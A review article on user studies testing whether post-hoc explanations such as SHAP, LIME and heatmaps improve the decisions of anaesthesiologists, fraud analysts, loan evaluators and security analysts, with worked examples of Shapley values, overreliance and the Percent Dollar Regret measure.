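# Do post-hoc explanations of AI outputs help domain experts? Evidence from user studies

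## What post-hoc explanations are and how their usefulness is measured

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an AI model's output, produced afterwards by a separate method. For example, a model might score a card payment at 0.60 for risk of fraud, and a second program might list the foreign address and the new card as the inputs that raised the score. Other explanations take the form of a coloured overlay on an X-ray, a few similar past cases, or a paragraph of written reasons. Explaining AI outputs became a research field in its own right after 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme on explainable AI. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes users' trust as that programme's central objective. Trust is an awkward objective because people can trust a model that is wrong. User studies with working professionals can apply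 a harder test by measuring whether a fraud analyst or doctor who sees the explanation makes better decisions than one who sees only the model's output.

### Why people ask for explanations

Explanations are meant to help experts use knowledge that the model lacks. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, imagine a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can use her knowledge of the disease to accept or reject the prediction. Their most persuasive real case, however, concerns a whole model rather than a single prediction. A text classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on test data, but explanations showed that it relied heavily on words such as "Posting" and "Host", a fault that was not apparent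 from the accuracy figure. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. This discovery helps a developer who has time to investigate the model. Most professionals use a model one case at a time, and an explanation that helps a developer debug it may not help a doctor treat a patient.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) say that people can do without explanations when a system's mistakes have minor consequences or when long use has shown that it works, and they give the sorting of postal codes as an example. They think explanations are needed when nobody can fully specify what the system should achieve. For example, a clinical model may optimise cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment.

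Researchers disagree about whether medicine fits that description. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus and no trend over time. Opponents of requiring explanations point out that doctors prescribe acetaminophen and metformin without fully knowing how they work, because the drugs have proved effective. Defenders reply that a drug's trial results hold up better in new settings than a model's. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during training, but could not grade many images from a Thai hospital because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a clinician can guard against this by comparing the patient with the people in the training data, which doesn't require an explanation of the output. That seems right,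 but it assumes the clinician has a description of the training data and time to read it.

The law also creates demand for explanations. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (consolidated text, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*) applies when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems. People who are seriously affected by the decision, and who consider the effect harmful, have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026), in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, called for this right because people cannot contest a decision whose grounds they cannot see. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*,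 finds both laws vague about what "meaningful" requires in a clinic. She adds that under the GDPR, a doctor who takes the final decision may weaken the patient's claim to an explanation, because the decision no longer counts as purely automated. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Both laws give the right to the patient or customer, not to the professional, so an organisation could in principle comply by providing explanations that do not improve its decisions.

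### The main types of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input factor, or feature, a score for how far it pushed the output up or down. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. The calculation starts from a base value, the output one would expect without knowing any of the features. It then adds the features one at a time and records how much each one moves the output. The size of a step can depend on which features came earlier, so SHAP averages over every possible order. For a feature *i* this gives the Shapley value:

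$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the full set of features, *S* is any group of features that excludes *i*, and *f(S)* is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which the features before *i* are exactly those in *S*.

For example, a fraud model might have two features, a foreign address and a new card, and a base value of 0.10. The address alone raises the score to 0.30, the card alone raises it to 0.20, and the two together raise it to 0.60. A feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in the two possible orderings, weighted equally. The address adds 0.20 when it comes first (from 0.10 to 0.30) and 0.40 when it comes second (from 0.20 to 0.60), so its Shapley value is 0.30. The card adds 0.10 when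 it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The two values sum to 0.50, which is the total rise from 0.10 to 0.60.

These attributions don't show how much of the rise comes from the two features in combination. Separately, the features add only 0.20 and 0.10. The remaining 0.20 comes from their combination, and SHAP splits it evenly between them. In a different model, the address alone might raise the score to 0.40, the card alone to 0.30, and both together to 0.60. This model has no combined effect, yet the attributions are again 0.30 and 0.20, so the analyst sees the same chart. If the analyst learns that the customer has moved abroad and decides to disregard the address, the natural step is to subtract 0.30 from the score, which leaves 0.30. That is correct for the second model, but the first model's score without the address is 0.20.

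Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions: they sum to the model's output, they give zero to a missing feature, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much as before. This is a good reason to prefer SHAP among additive methods, but it does not show that an additive list is what an analyst needs. Exact calculation is also impractical for most real models, because the number of feature groups doubles with each new feature and exceeds a million at twenty features. In practice, programs estimate the values from samples, often assuming that the features are independent, which is seldom true of real data.

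LIME, the method that Ribeiro and his colleagues proposed, scores features by running the model on many altered copies of the case, made for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs, counting the copies nearest to the original most heavily, and shows the user the features with the largest weights. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only that the sum will resemble the model near that one case, and they concede that even this can fail where the model behaves very irregularly. Because LIME draws the copies at random, its explanation of the same case may also vary between runs. They call the method fairly robust to this sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations that users should not overlook.

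For images, the usual explanation is a heatmap, or saliency map, in which colour marks the regions that most influenced the output. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a common way of making one. The image models used in the paper turn a picture into a stack of small grids, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score for a chosen label depends on each grid in the last layer that produces them, adds the grids together weighted by that dependence, drops the negative values, and lays the result over the picture. In two of the networks, the grid had only 14 by 14 cells, which is why the coloured patches look blurred.

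A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a model's output, but not what the model detected there. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Selvaraju and colleagues had seen this problem in older methods that work pixel by pixel, and their method, Grad-CAM, partly fixes it. In a picture with a cat and a dog, its map for "cat" marks only the cat. The rest of Rudin's objection still applies, because a radiologist cannot tell from a bright patch over the lower left lung whether the model responded to a shadow, a rib or a tube.

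Explanations can also show the user similar past cases with their known outcomes. These are easy to read, but two cases that are similar by the model's measure may not be similar by a doctor's. Written reasons may come from a template that turns attribution scores into sentences, or from a language model that justifies its own answer, which Afroogh and colleagues call self-explanation. Such text is not guaranteed to match the computation behind the answer, and fluent prose makes a mismatch hard to spot.

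An inherently interpretable model needs no post-hoc explanation, because a person can read the model's own steps. Rudin's example is a list of three if-then rules that uses age and number of past crimes to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use and that takes more than 130 inputs. She argues that simple models usually perform about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful variables, so the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth. Ankolekar repeats the more common view that requiring transparency can reduce diagnostic accuracy. Rudin's position leaves some room for this view, since her claim is strongest for tables of data and she grants that deep learning brought major gains on images.

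Rudin argues that if a post-hoc explanation matched the model everywhere, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Every post-hoc explanation therefore departs from the model somewhere, and the user does not know where. Even when its predictions match the model's, it may reach them for the wrong reasons. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the American data, so an explanation could mimic a model's predictions with a rule about race although the model never uses race. Rudin concludes that users should trust neither an explanation that is wrong a tenth of the time nor the model behind it. Her premises are sound, but the conclusion does not follow from them, because professionals often do better with imperfect instruments than without them. Researchers therefore have to measure how much an imperfect explanation helps.

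### What the studies measure

Researchers have measured four kinds of outcome. Comprehension is whether the user understands the model. The standard test is forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In a variant, the person must say what change to the input would change the output. Self-reported trust is the confidence in the system that users report on a questionnaire.

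Reliance is whether users follow a model's advice. Overreliance means accepting the advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Trust calibration is how closely a user's trust matches whether the model is right, so a well-calibrated user accepts nearly all correct advice and very little incorrect advice. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without looking for evidence against it, is one cause of overreliance.

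Decision quality is how well the person does the task, and researchers usually also record the time taken. Plain accuracy is misleading when one answer is rare, since an analyst who approves every payment will be right most of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the person's accuracy on positive cases and their accuracy on negative cases.

Comprehension and self-reported trust are the easiest of these to measure but poor substitutes for the rest. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* that hardly anyone has to predict a model's output at work. They also cite experiments in which neither forward simulation nor users' own ratings of the explanations predicted performance on the real task.

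Explanations can also improve users' decisions slightly while making them accept much more wrong advice. Suppose an AI gives the right answer in 80 of 100 yes/no cases. Because there are only two options, a user who rejects a wrong answer chooses the right one. Without explanations, the user accepts 70 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, and so makes 70 + 10 = 80 correct decisions. With explanations that are persuasive whether or not the AI is right, the user accepts 78 of the right answers and 17 of the wrong ones, and makes 78 + 3 = 81 correct decisions. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, while overreliance, the share of wrong answers accepted, rises from 50% to 85%.

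| AI right on | Explanations | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | None | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
| 80 of 100 | Persuasive | 78 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 81 |
| 60 of 100 | None | 52.5 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 72.5 |
| 60 of 100 | Persuasive | 58.5 of 60 | 6 of 40 | 64.5 |

The lower half of the table keeps the user's acceptance rates the same but makes the AI less accurate, so that it is right on only 60 cases (the half cases are averages). The explanations' one-point gain becomes an eight-point loss. Without explanations, this user corrected enough of the AI's mistakes to beat it by 12.5 points, and the persuasive explanations remove most of that margin. They raised acceptance of right advice by 10 percentage points and of wrong advice by 35, so they help only if right advice is more than three and a half times as common as wrong advice,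 which requires an AI that is right more than about 78% of the time.

Trust calibration got worse in both halves of the table. The user accepted right advice 37.5 percentage points more often than wrong advice before the explanations, but only 12.5 points more often afterwards. Explanations that only make people more compliant can therefore appear to help in an experiment with a good model, and the same explanations would do harm if the model later got worse. Researchers decide how many wrong predictions go into an experiment, so a total score means little without the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. The severity of each kind of error also matters, since one more missed tumour may outweigh several false alarms.

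### The prediction-only comparison

These calculations all require two sets of decisions that differ only in whether people saw the explanation. One set comes from people who see the case, the model's output and the explanation. The other comes from a prediction-only condition, in which people see only the case and the output. Many researchers have instead compared people who have the whole system with people who have no AI, which mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the prediction.

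The best-known example is Prescience, a system that predicts hypoxaemia, a dangerous fall in blood oxygen, during surgery. It lists the factors behind each prediction, such as a high body mass index or a low volume of air per breath. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues describe it in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (2017; final journal version 2018). They trained and tested it on records from about 53,000 procedures at two hospitals. Five practising anaesthesiologists then worked through recorded operations and estimated the patient's risk, in 198 cases before the operation began and at 523 moments during operations, when they estimated the risk over the next five minutes. Each doctor had the system's help on only one half of the tasks, so that nobody judged the same case twice.

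Lundberg and colleagues scored the estimates by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case that ended in hypoxaemia received a higher risk estimate than one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For estimates made before surgery, the doctors' AUC was 0.60 on their own and 0.76 with Prescience. For estimates made during surgery, it was 0.66 and 0.78. They extrapolated from the results during surgery that doctors who now anticipate 15% of hypoxaemia events might anticipate 30% with Prescience.

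These are large gains, but every doctor who had help saw the risk figure and the explanation together. Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that the study provides no evidence for the value of the explanations themselves, and the results support this conclusion. Prescience alone scored 0.83 before surgery and 0.81 during it, better than the doctors it assisted, so a doctor who ignored the explanation and copied the risk figure would have improved more than these doctors did. Lundberg and colleagues also observed that when the doctors moved their estimate away from the system's, they were more likely to be wrong than right. We would expect the opposite if the explanations had taught them to recognise the model's mistakes. The study had no group of doctors who saw only the risk figure. Such a group might have scored 0.70 or 0.80, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped, had no effect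 or made the doctors' estimates worse.

### Three levels of evaluation

Studies also differ in how close they come to real work. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels. In functionally-grounded evaluation, no people are involved, and an algorithm scores the explanation on a formal property, such as its fidelity to the model or the number of features it uses. Lundberg and colleagues ran a check of this sort when they altered inputs to Prescience and compared the change in its output with the explanations. In human-grounded evaluation, people, often laypeople, do a simplified task. In a study by Selvaraju and colleagues, for example, untrained users used heatmaps to tell a stronger image model from a weaker one. In application-grounded evaluation, practitioners do all or part of their real task, and the researcher judges the explanation by how well it serves the goals of that work.

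Evaluation becomes much more expensive from one level to the next. An algorithm can score thousands of explanations overnight and lay volunteers are inexpensive to recruit, but a study with anaesthesiologists may include only five. The cheaper levels are useful for tasks such as weeding out methods that misdescribe the model, but success there does not guarantee that an explanation will help experts. An explanation can match the model closely and still be of no use to anyone. The doctor in the flu example benefits because she can compare the listed symptoms with what she knows of the disease, which a volunteer without medical training cannot do. Studies with lay people could therefore mislead in either direction, since experts might catch errors that lay people miss, or might not need an explanation that lay people find helpful.

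A study can go wrong even when practitioners take part, as the Prescience experiment shows. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore set four requirements: the real task, with a measure of success that reflects what the organisation wants; real data from the place of use; real users who do the job professionally; and a design with the right comparison groups and enough cases to detect a difference. Lundberg and colleagues came close on data and users. However, their doctors judged recordings, and the researchers had selected the cases so that hypoxaemia occurred in about half of those before surgery and a third of those during it, far more often than in ordinary practice. Their study also fails the fourth requirement because of its missing comparison group. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, report that SHAP has become the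 dominant explanation method in anaesthesiology and that the field still has no standardised framework for evaluating explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues tried to meet all four requirements in their own experiment with professional fraud analysts.

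## Fraud analysts reviewing card payments

The same three professional fraud analysts took part in two experiments on explanations, both using real card payments to one large online merchant. The merchant's model, a random forest, averages the outputs of many decision trees to score each payment's fraud risk from 0 to 1000. The system approves payments that score below 500 (82.1% of the total) and declines those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the payments in between, plus some that the merchant's own rules flag. They can see more than a hundred details of each payment, such as the billing and shipping addresses, the location of the buyer's internet connection and the card's history. The business measures both the correctness and the speed of their work.

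An explanation could help by pointing the analyst to the few details that matter. Both experiments tested three feature-attribution methods: LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees), and TreeInterpreter (which follows how the score changes along the branches of each tree). The analyst saw the six features with the largest effect on the score, shown in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it.

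### A balanced sample and plain accuracy

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave the analysts information in three stages. The analysts judged 200 payments from the transaction data alone, then 200 with the model's score as well, and then 300 for each explanation method, with the data, score and explanation. They could only accept or decline each payment. The researchers chose the payments so that about half were fraudulent, and they measured plain accuracy.

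With the data alone, the analysts were right on 62.0% of payments and spent 59.5 seconds on each. When they also saw the score, they spent 44.6 seconds but were right only 51.0% of the time, barely better than chance. With explanations, accuracy rose to between 56.5% (TreeInterpreter) and 59.7% (TreeSHAP). The score seemed to have made the analysts hasty, and the explanations seemed to have restored some of the lost accuracy.

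The evidence for that recovery was weak. Jesus and colleagues report that no explanation method led to significantly different accuracy from the score alone, even though they used a lenient threshold that accepts a one-in-ten chance of finding a difference where none exists. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described this result as a statistically significant gain, which makes the results of the two experiments look more different than they are.

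The three methods also gave the analysts different reasons for the same score. On average, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their six features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. LIME listed the same feature in 89.7% of its explanations, so the analysts kept seeing it whether or not the payment was fraudulent. They rated LIME lowest for helping them decide quickly.

The balanced sample affected the results more than any of this. In every condition the analysts declined only about a fifth to a quarter of the payments, although half were fraudulent. Approving most payments is sensible in their real job, where about 15% of the payments they review are fraudulent, but it guarantees a poor score in this experiment. Judging from the published error rates, fraud also made up a smaller share of payments in the data-only condition (about 46%) than in the score condition (53%),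 so approving most payments lowered the analysts' accuracy more in the score condition. Balanced accuracy, which removes this effect, fell 7 points when the analysts saw the score, from 60.1% to 52.7%, while plain accuracy fell 11 points.

If the analysts had kept the same error rates on a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been 77.0% with the data alone, 72.1% with the score, and between 78.1% and 80.5% with explanations. All three explanation methods would have beaten the data-only condition, which came first in the published ranking. The order changes only because declining few honest payments adds more to accuracy when most payments are honest.

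### Percent Dollar Regret

Accuracy has another fault in this job, since it treats a $20 order and a $2,000 order alike and makes a blocked sale as bad as a missed fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced it with Percent Dollar Regret, the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions:

$$\text{PDR} = 1-\frac{\text{realised revenue}}{\text{possible revenue}} = \frac{(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,V_{\text{blocked}}+|\alpha|\,V_{\text{missed}}}{(1+\lambda)\,V_{\text{legitimate}}}$$

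Here *V* stands for the total dollar value of the legitimate payments that the analyst blocked, of the frauds that the analyst missed, and of all legitimate payments. The other letters describe what happens to the merchant afterwards:

- λ is the customer's future business as a multiple of the present order, which the researchers set at 3. A legitimate sale is therefore worth 1 + 3 = 4 times its price.
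- β is the chance that a blocked customer gives up on the order instead of paying some other way, set at 0.5. δ is the chance that the customer never returns, set at 0.1. A wrongly blocked sale therefore costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its price.
- α is the weight of a missed fraud. The paper writes it as −3 because it counts as negative revenue, so as a cost it is 3 times the price. It covers the refund, the lost goods and the fees, and also the risks of attracting more fraudsters and incurring penalties from card processors.

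Suppose an analyst reviews ten payments of $100 each, eight legitimate and two fraudulent, and blocks one legitimate payment and misses one fraud. The possible revenue is 8 × $400 = $3,200. The blocked sale costs $80 and the missed fraud $300, so the regret is 380/3,200, or 11.9%. If the analyst had instead blocked two legitimate payments and caught both frauds, accuracy would be the same 80%, but the regret would be only 160/3,200, or 5%.

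Under these costs, declining a payment saves the merchant money on average once the chance of fraud passes 0.8/(0.8 + 3), or about 21%. An analyst who wants to be right as often as possible would decline only when that chance is above 50%. An explanation that makes analysts more suspicious could therefore lower their accuracy and still save the merchant money.

The table applies both changes to the error rates from the 2021 experiment. The last two columns assume that 15% of payments are fraudulent, that all payments are the same size, and that the analysts' error rates would not change with the mix of payments.

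| 2021 condition | Frauds caught | Good payments declined | Accuracy, as reported | Accuracy at 15% fraud | Regret at 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 35.9% | 15.7% | 62.0% | 77.0% | 11.6% |
| Data and score | 25.0% | 19.6% | 51.0% | 72.1% | 13.8% |
| With LIME | 27.0% | 10.1% | 58.6% | 80.5% | 11.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 25.6% | 12.7% | 56.5% | 78.1% | 12.4% |
| With TreeSHAP | 31.1% | 12.0% | 59.7% | 79.5% | 11.5% |

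The same decisions support three different conclusions, depending on the measure. Data alone does best on a balanced sample, LIME has the highest accuracy at the real fraud rate, and data alone, LIME and TreeSHAP have almost the same regret. An analyst who approved every payment would be 85% accurate at the real fraud rate, better than any row of the table, with a regret of 13.2%.

### The experiment at the real fraud rate

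Amarasinghe and colleagues then repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. The team came from Carnegie Mellon University, Stanford and Feedzai, the company where most of the 2021 authors worked. They kept the fraud rate at its actual 15% and used 500 new payments in each condition. Analysts could also escalate doubtful payments to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The researchers assumed that this colleague always decides correctly but takes ten minutes, so they added 600 seconds to the decision time for each escalation.

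The study also included two placebo conditions. One showed explanations that listed randomly chosen features, and the other showed explanations that listed details irrelevant to fraud, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the buyer's IP address. If analysts did better with TreeSHAP than with the score alone, but did just as well with random features, the benefit would come from having something extra to look at and not from the content of the explanation.

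The fourth column of the results table shows the published times minus the assumed ten minutes per escalation, which is roughly the time the analysts themselves spent.

| Condition | Regret | Seconds per decision | Seconds without escalation penalty | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 43.8 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 38.1 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
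| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 48.1 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 48.8 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 42.1 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| Random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 49.1 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 52.6 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

This time, the model's score cut the average decision time by 28 seconds and raised accuracy by almost 6 points, whereas in 2021 it had lowered accuracy by 11 points. The real reversal between the two experiments is therefore in the effect of the score, not of the explanations. But the score did not significantly reduce regret. The analysts blocked fewer legitimate payments (12.0%, down from 18.7%) but caught no more fraud, and missed fraud is the more expensive mistake. Most of the time saved also came from fewer escalations. Without the ten-minute penalty for escalating,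 the score saved the analysts about 6 seconds per payment.

Adding an explanation to the score did not significantly improve regret, accuracy or escalations with any of the three methods. Analysts were slower by about 16 seconds with TreeSHAP and 14 with TreeInterpreter, both statistically significant differences. LIME had the highest accuracy of all seven conditions but the worst regret.

The placebos did about as well as the real explanations. With random features, the analysts' regret was 9.0%, about the same as with the score alone and a little lower than with any real method. Analysts appear 11 seconds slower with TreeSHAP than with random features, but only because they escalated more payments with TreeSHAP and each escalation was assumed to take ten minutes. They seem to have spent about 10 seconds per payment looking at the six features, whether those came from TreeSHAP or were random.

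### More confidence, no better decisions

The analysts' own ratings, taken alone, would suggest that explanations work. After each decision, they rated their confidence and the quality of the information they had. They said they were sure in 12% of cases with the data alone and 24% with the score, and explanations added more than 10 percentage points. The share of cases in which they rated the information 4 or 5 out of 5 rose from 43% to 54% with the score, and by about another 10 points with explanations.

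When the explanations listed random and irrelevant features, the analysts' confidence fell back to about what it was with the score alone. They also rated the information as worse than the data alone, even though they could still see the same data. So they could tell plausible explanations from irrelevant ones. But the plausible explanations did not improve their decisions, which suggests that these lists mostly confirmed what the analysts would have decided anyway.

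Self-reports can also understate how much explanations help. *Preference for Explainable AI* found that people acting as loan officers in an experiment undervalued explanations even when the explanations improved their decisions.

### Could the experiment have missed a benefit?

The study had only three analysts, who were all the analysts available for this system. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that the slowdowns remained when they controlled for the analyst and the value of the payment, which rules out one slow analyst as the cause. We can't tell from this how other analysts would respond, or whether novices would gain more than people who already know which details to look at.

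The experiment also included too few payments to measure losses precisely. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same data in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations with Simulated User Studies* and calculated 90% intervals for the analysts' regret. With the score alone, regret was 9.2%, slightly above the original figure, with an interval from 6.8% to 11.2%. For TreeSHAP, the interval ran from 7.8% to 11.6%. Combining the two intervals, TreeSHAP could have lowered regret by a little over 2 percentage points or raised it by a little over 3. A cut of 2 points would remove more than a fifth of the analysts' losses. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts down, but much weaker evidence that explanations have no effect on losses.

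The drop in frauds caught could also easily be due to chance. Analysts caught 49.3% of frauds with the score and around 39% with explanations, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the difference is about eight payments. But the drop could be real, which would mean that explanations made analysts worse at catching fraud.

The payments also differed between conditions. Martin and colleagues calculated that following the fraud model alone would have lost the merchant 10.2% on the payments in the TreeInterpreter condition and 16.4% on those in the LIME condition. The analysts using LIME had apparently received harder or costlier payments. Their regret of 11.6% was the worst in the table, but it was well below the model's 16.4% on the same payments, so it is weak evidence against LIME.

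The order of the conditions is a harder problem. The analysts worked first with the data only, then with the score, then with TreeSHAP and the other explanations, and finally with the two placebos. Practice normally makes people faster, so it may explain part of the time the score appeared to save. It does not easily explain the slowdown that followed, which makes that finding more convincing. But TreeSHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw in this experiment, and they had days or weeks to learn to ignore the list before they reached the placebos. Amarasinghe and colleagues raise this possibility. The analysts may also have grown tired or more lenient. They approved 80.8% of payments with the score alone and 85.8% in the irrelevant-features condition, where they caught only 29.9% of frauds.

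All of this evidence comes from one merchant and one kind of payment. The analysts mainly saw cases where the model's score was inconclusive, and explaining an inconclusive score may not help much. They also got no feedback on their decisions, although they told the researchers that they normally learn from feedback. If analysts found out each week which frauds they had missed, they might gradually learn when the red and green lists are useful.

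### What the analysts asked for

Martin and colleagues tested whether the problem lay with the analysts or with the explanations. They trained a separate computer model to spot fraud from the same material that the analysts had seen, once with the explanations and once without. This simulated user should do better with the explanations if they make fraud easier to predict. Its regret was 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with TreeSHAP, 10.3% with LIME and 9.7% with no explanation, but the uncertainty was too large to separate them. This agrees with the analysts' results, but the test is limited because an explanation is calculated from the payment and the model and so contains no new facts about the buyer. If an explanation helps, it does so by saving a busy person from searching through more than a hundred details, which isn't a difficulty for a computer.

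The explanations also did not direct analysts' attention especially well. Martin and colleagues asked the three analysts to rate each feature from 0 to 4 for its importance to various reasons for accepting or declining a payment. The features in the explanations averaged between 2.05 (LIME) and 2.21 (TreeInterpreter) for fraudulent payments, around the middle of the scale, and less than 1.3 for legitimate ones. The analysts said that all the features matter about equally when a payment is legitimate. This makes sense, because one mismatched address can reveal a fraud, but judging a payment legitimate means checking that nothing looks wrong. A list of six features therefore suits only fraudulent payments, and most of the payments that analysts review are legitimate.

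In interviews after the main experiment, the analysts asked for context for the highlighted features, such as how these had lined up with past decisions, so that they could learn over time how far to trust them. They also wanted the explanation to bring the relevant details forward on the screen so that they had less to read. In the experiment, the explanation had been an extra panel added to the existing information. Martin and colleagues tested something like the second idea on their simulated user by removing the payment data and leaving only the score and the six features. Regret rose only from 7.1% to 7.2% with TreeInterpreter, but from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME. A shorter screen might therefore save time with little increase in regret for some explanation methods, but none of these experiments tested it on the analysts.

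Bank staff have described similar needs. In *Towards Design Principles for User-Centric Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*, Cirqueira, Helfert and Bezbradica (2021) listed 13 tasks that fraud experts carry out when they review a suspicious case, and discussed with experts at a European bank which explanations would suit those tasks. Feature importance is only one of the resulting requirements. The experts also compare a case with similar and dissimilar earlier ones, look at how its details relate to each other, and want to know how confident the system is and where it tends to fail. SHAP scores hide the relationships between details because they split a combined effect among the features. Cirqueira and colleagues did not measure whether explanations that meet these requirements improve anyone's decisions, and the confidence ratings above are a reason for caution about relying on what experts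 say they want.

### Loan evaluators did benefit

Results from lending experiments have been more favorable to explanations. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or did not, so the design includes the prediction-only condition. Joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone. Lu said in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that showing the rationale did not make evaluators disagree with the algorithm much more often, but did make their disagreements more selective and more often right. They did best when they overrode the algorithm because its reasons seemed to contradict each other, but disagreeing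 too often made the results worse. Together, the evaluators and the algorithm turned away fewer creditworthy borrowers without approving significantly more bad loans.

Information about the applicant seems to matter as well. In *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025), Lu and Zhang report a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators given only extensive information or only explanations did not improve on the machine's decisions. When they had both, the default rate was significantly lower than with the machine alone. Lu and Zhang think the combination prompted evaluators to reconsider the case and connect newly noticed details with ones they had overlooked.

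The fraud analysts did not improve even though they had both extensive information and explanations. One possible reason is the kind of case they saw. Lu describes the lending algorithm as highly accurate, with humans contributing a small number of corrections. When most recommendations are right and most explanations look sensible, an odd explanation is a useful warning. The fraud analysts mainly reviewed payments with middling scores, where it is normal for some features to raise the score and others to lower it. Mixed reasons would therefore be of little help in judging whether the model was wrong.

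## Security analysts handling alerts

Like fraud analysts, security analysts check cases that software has flagged, but they face far more of them. They work in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network for attacks. Monitoring tools raise an alert when they detect something suspicious, such as a run of failed logins or an unusually large file transfer, and an analyst decides whether the threat is real, a step called triage. *Too Much to Trust* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 3,832 alerts a day, 62% of which analysts ignore. Junior (tier 1) analysts do most of the triage, dismissing alerts or passing them to tier 2 analysts to investigate. Tier 3 analysts look for attackers the tools have missed.

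Explanations could speed up triage by showing analysts where to look. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) shows why that might help. Twelve full-time analysts at a European security operations centre had half an hour to judge six real cases from their own network, using their usual tools and no AI. They judged 83% of the cases correctly, but only 39% of their written reasons matched the real cause. In one case, ordinary work by software developers had set off the alarms. Eleven analysts recognised the false alarm, but only one could say why it was false. Several complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the company's device database.

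These analysts therefore struggled to find the relevant facts. But they usually made the right decision even though they couldn't give the right reason for it, so a good explanation might improve their written records more than their decisions.

### An experiment on blocking malicious domains

Attackers register internet domains to host fake login pages or to send commands to infected computers. A company can block these domains, but if it blocks a legitimate one, its staff may lose a service they need. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) had 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge make these blocking decisions with an AI, and tested whether explaining the AI's decisions made a difference. Each person worked under only one condition. The researchers measured task performance and asked participants about their trust in the system, its usability and their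 workload.

Explanations did not improve performance, and they did not increase perceived workload or trust. Participants with domain knowledge reported lower trust after working with the AI and its explanations.

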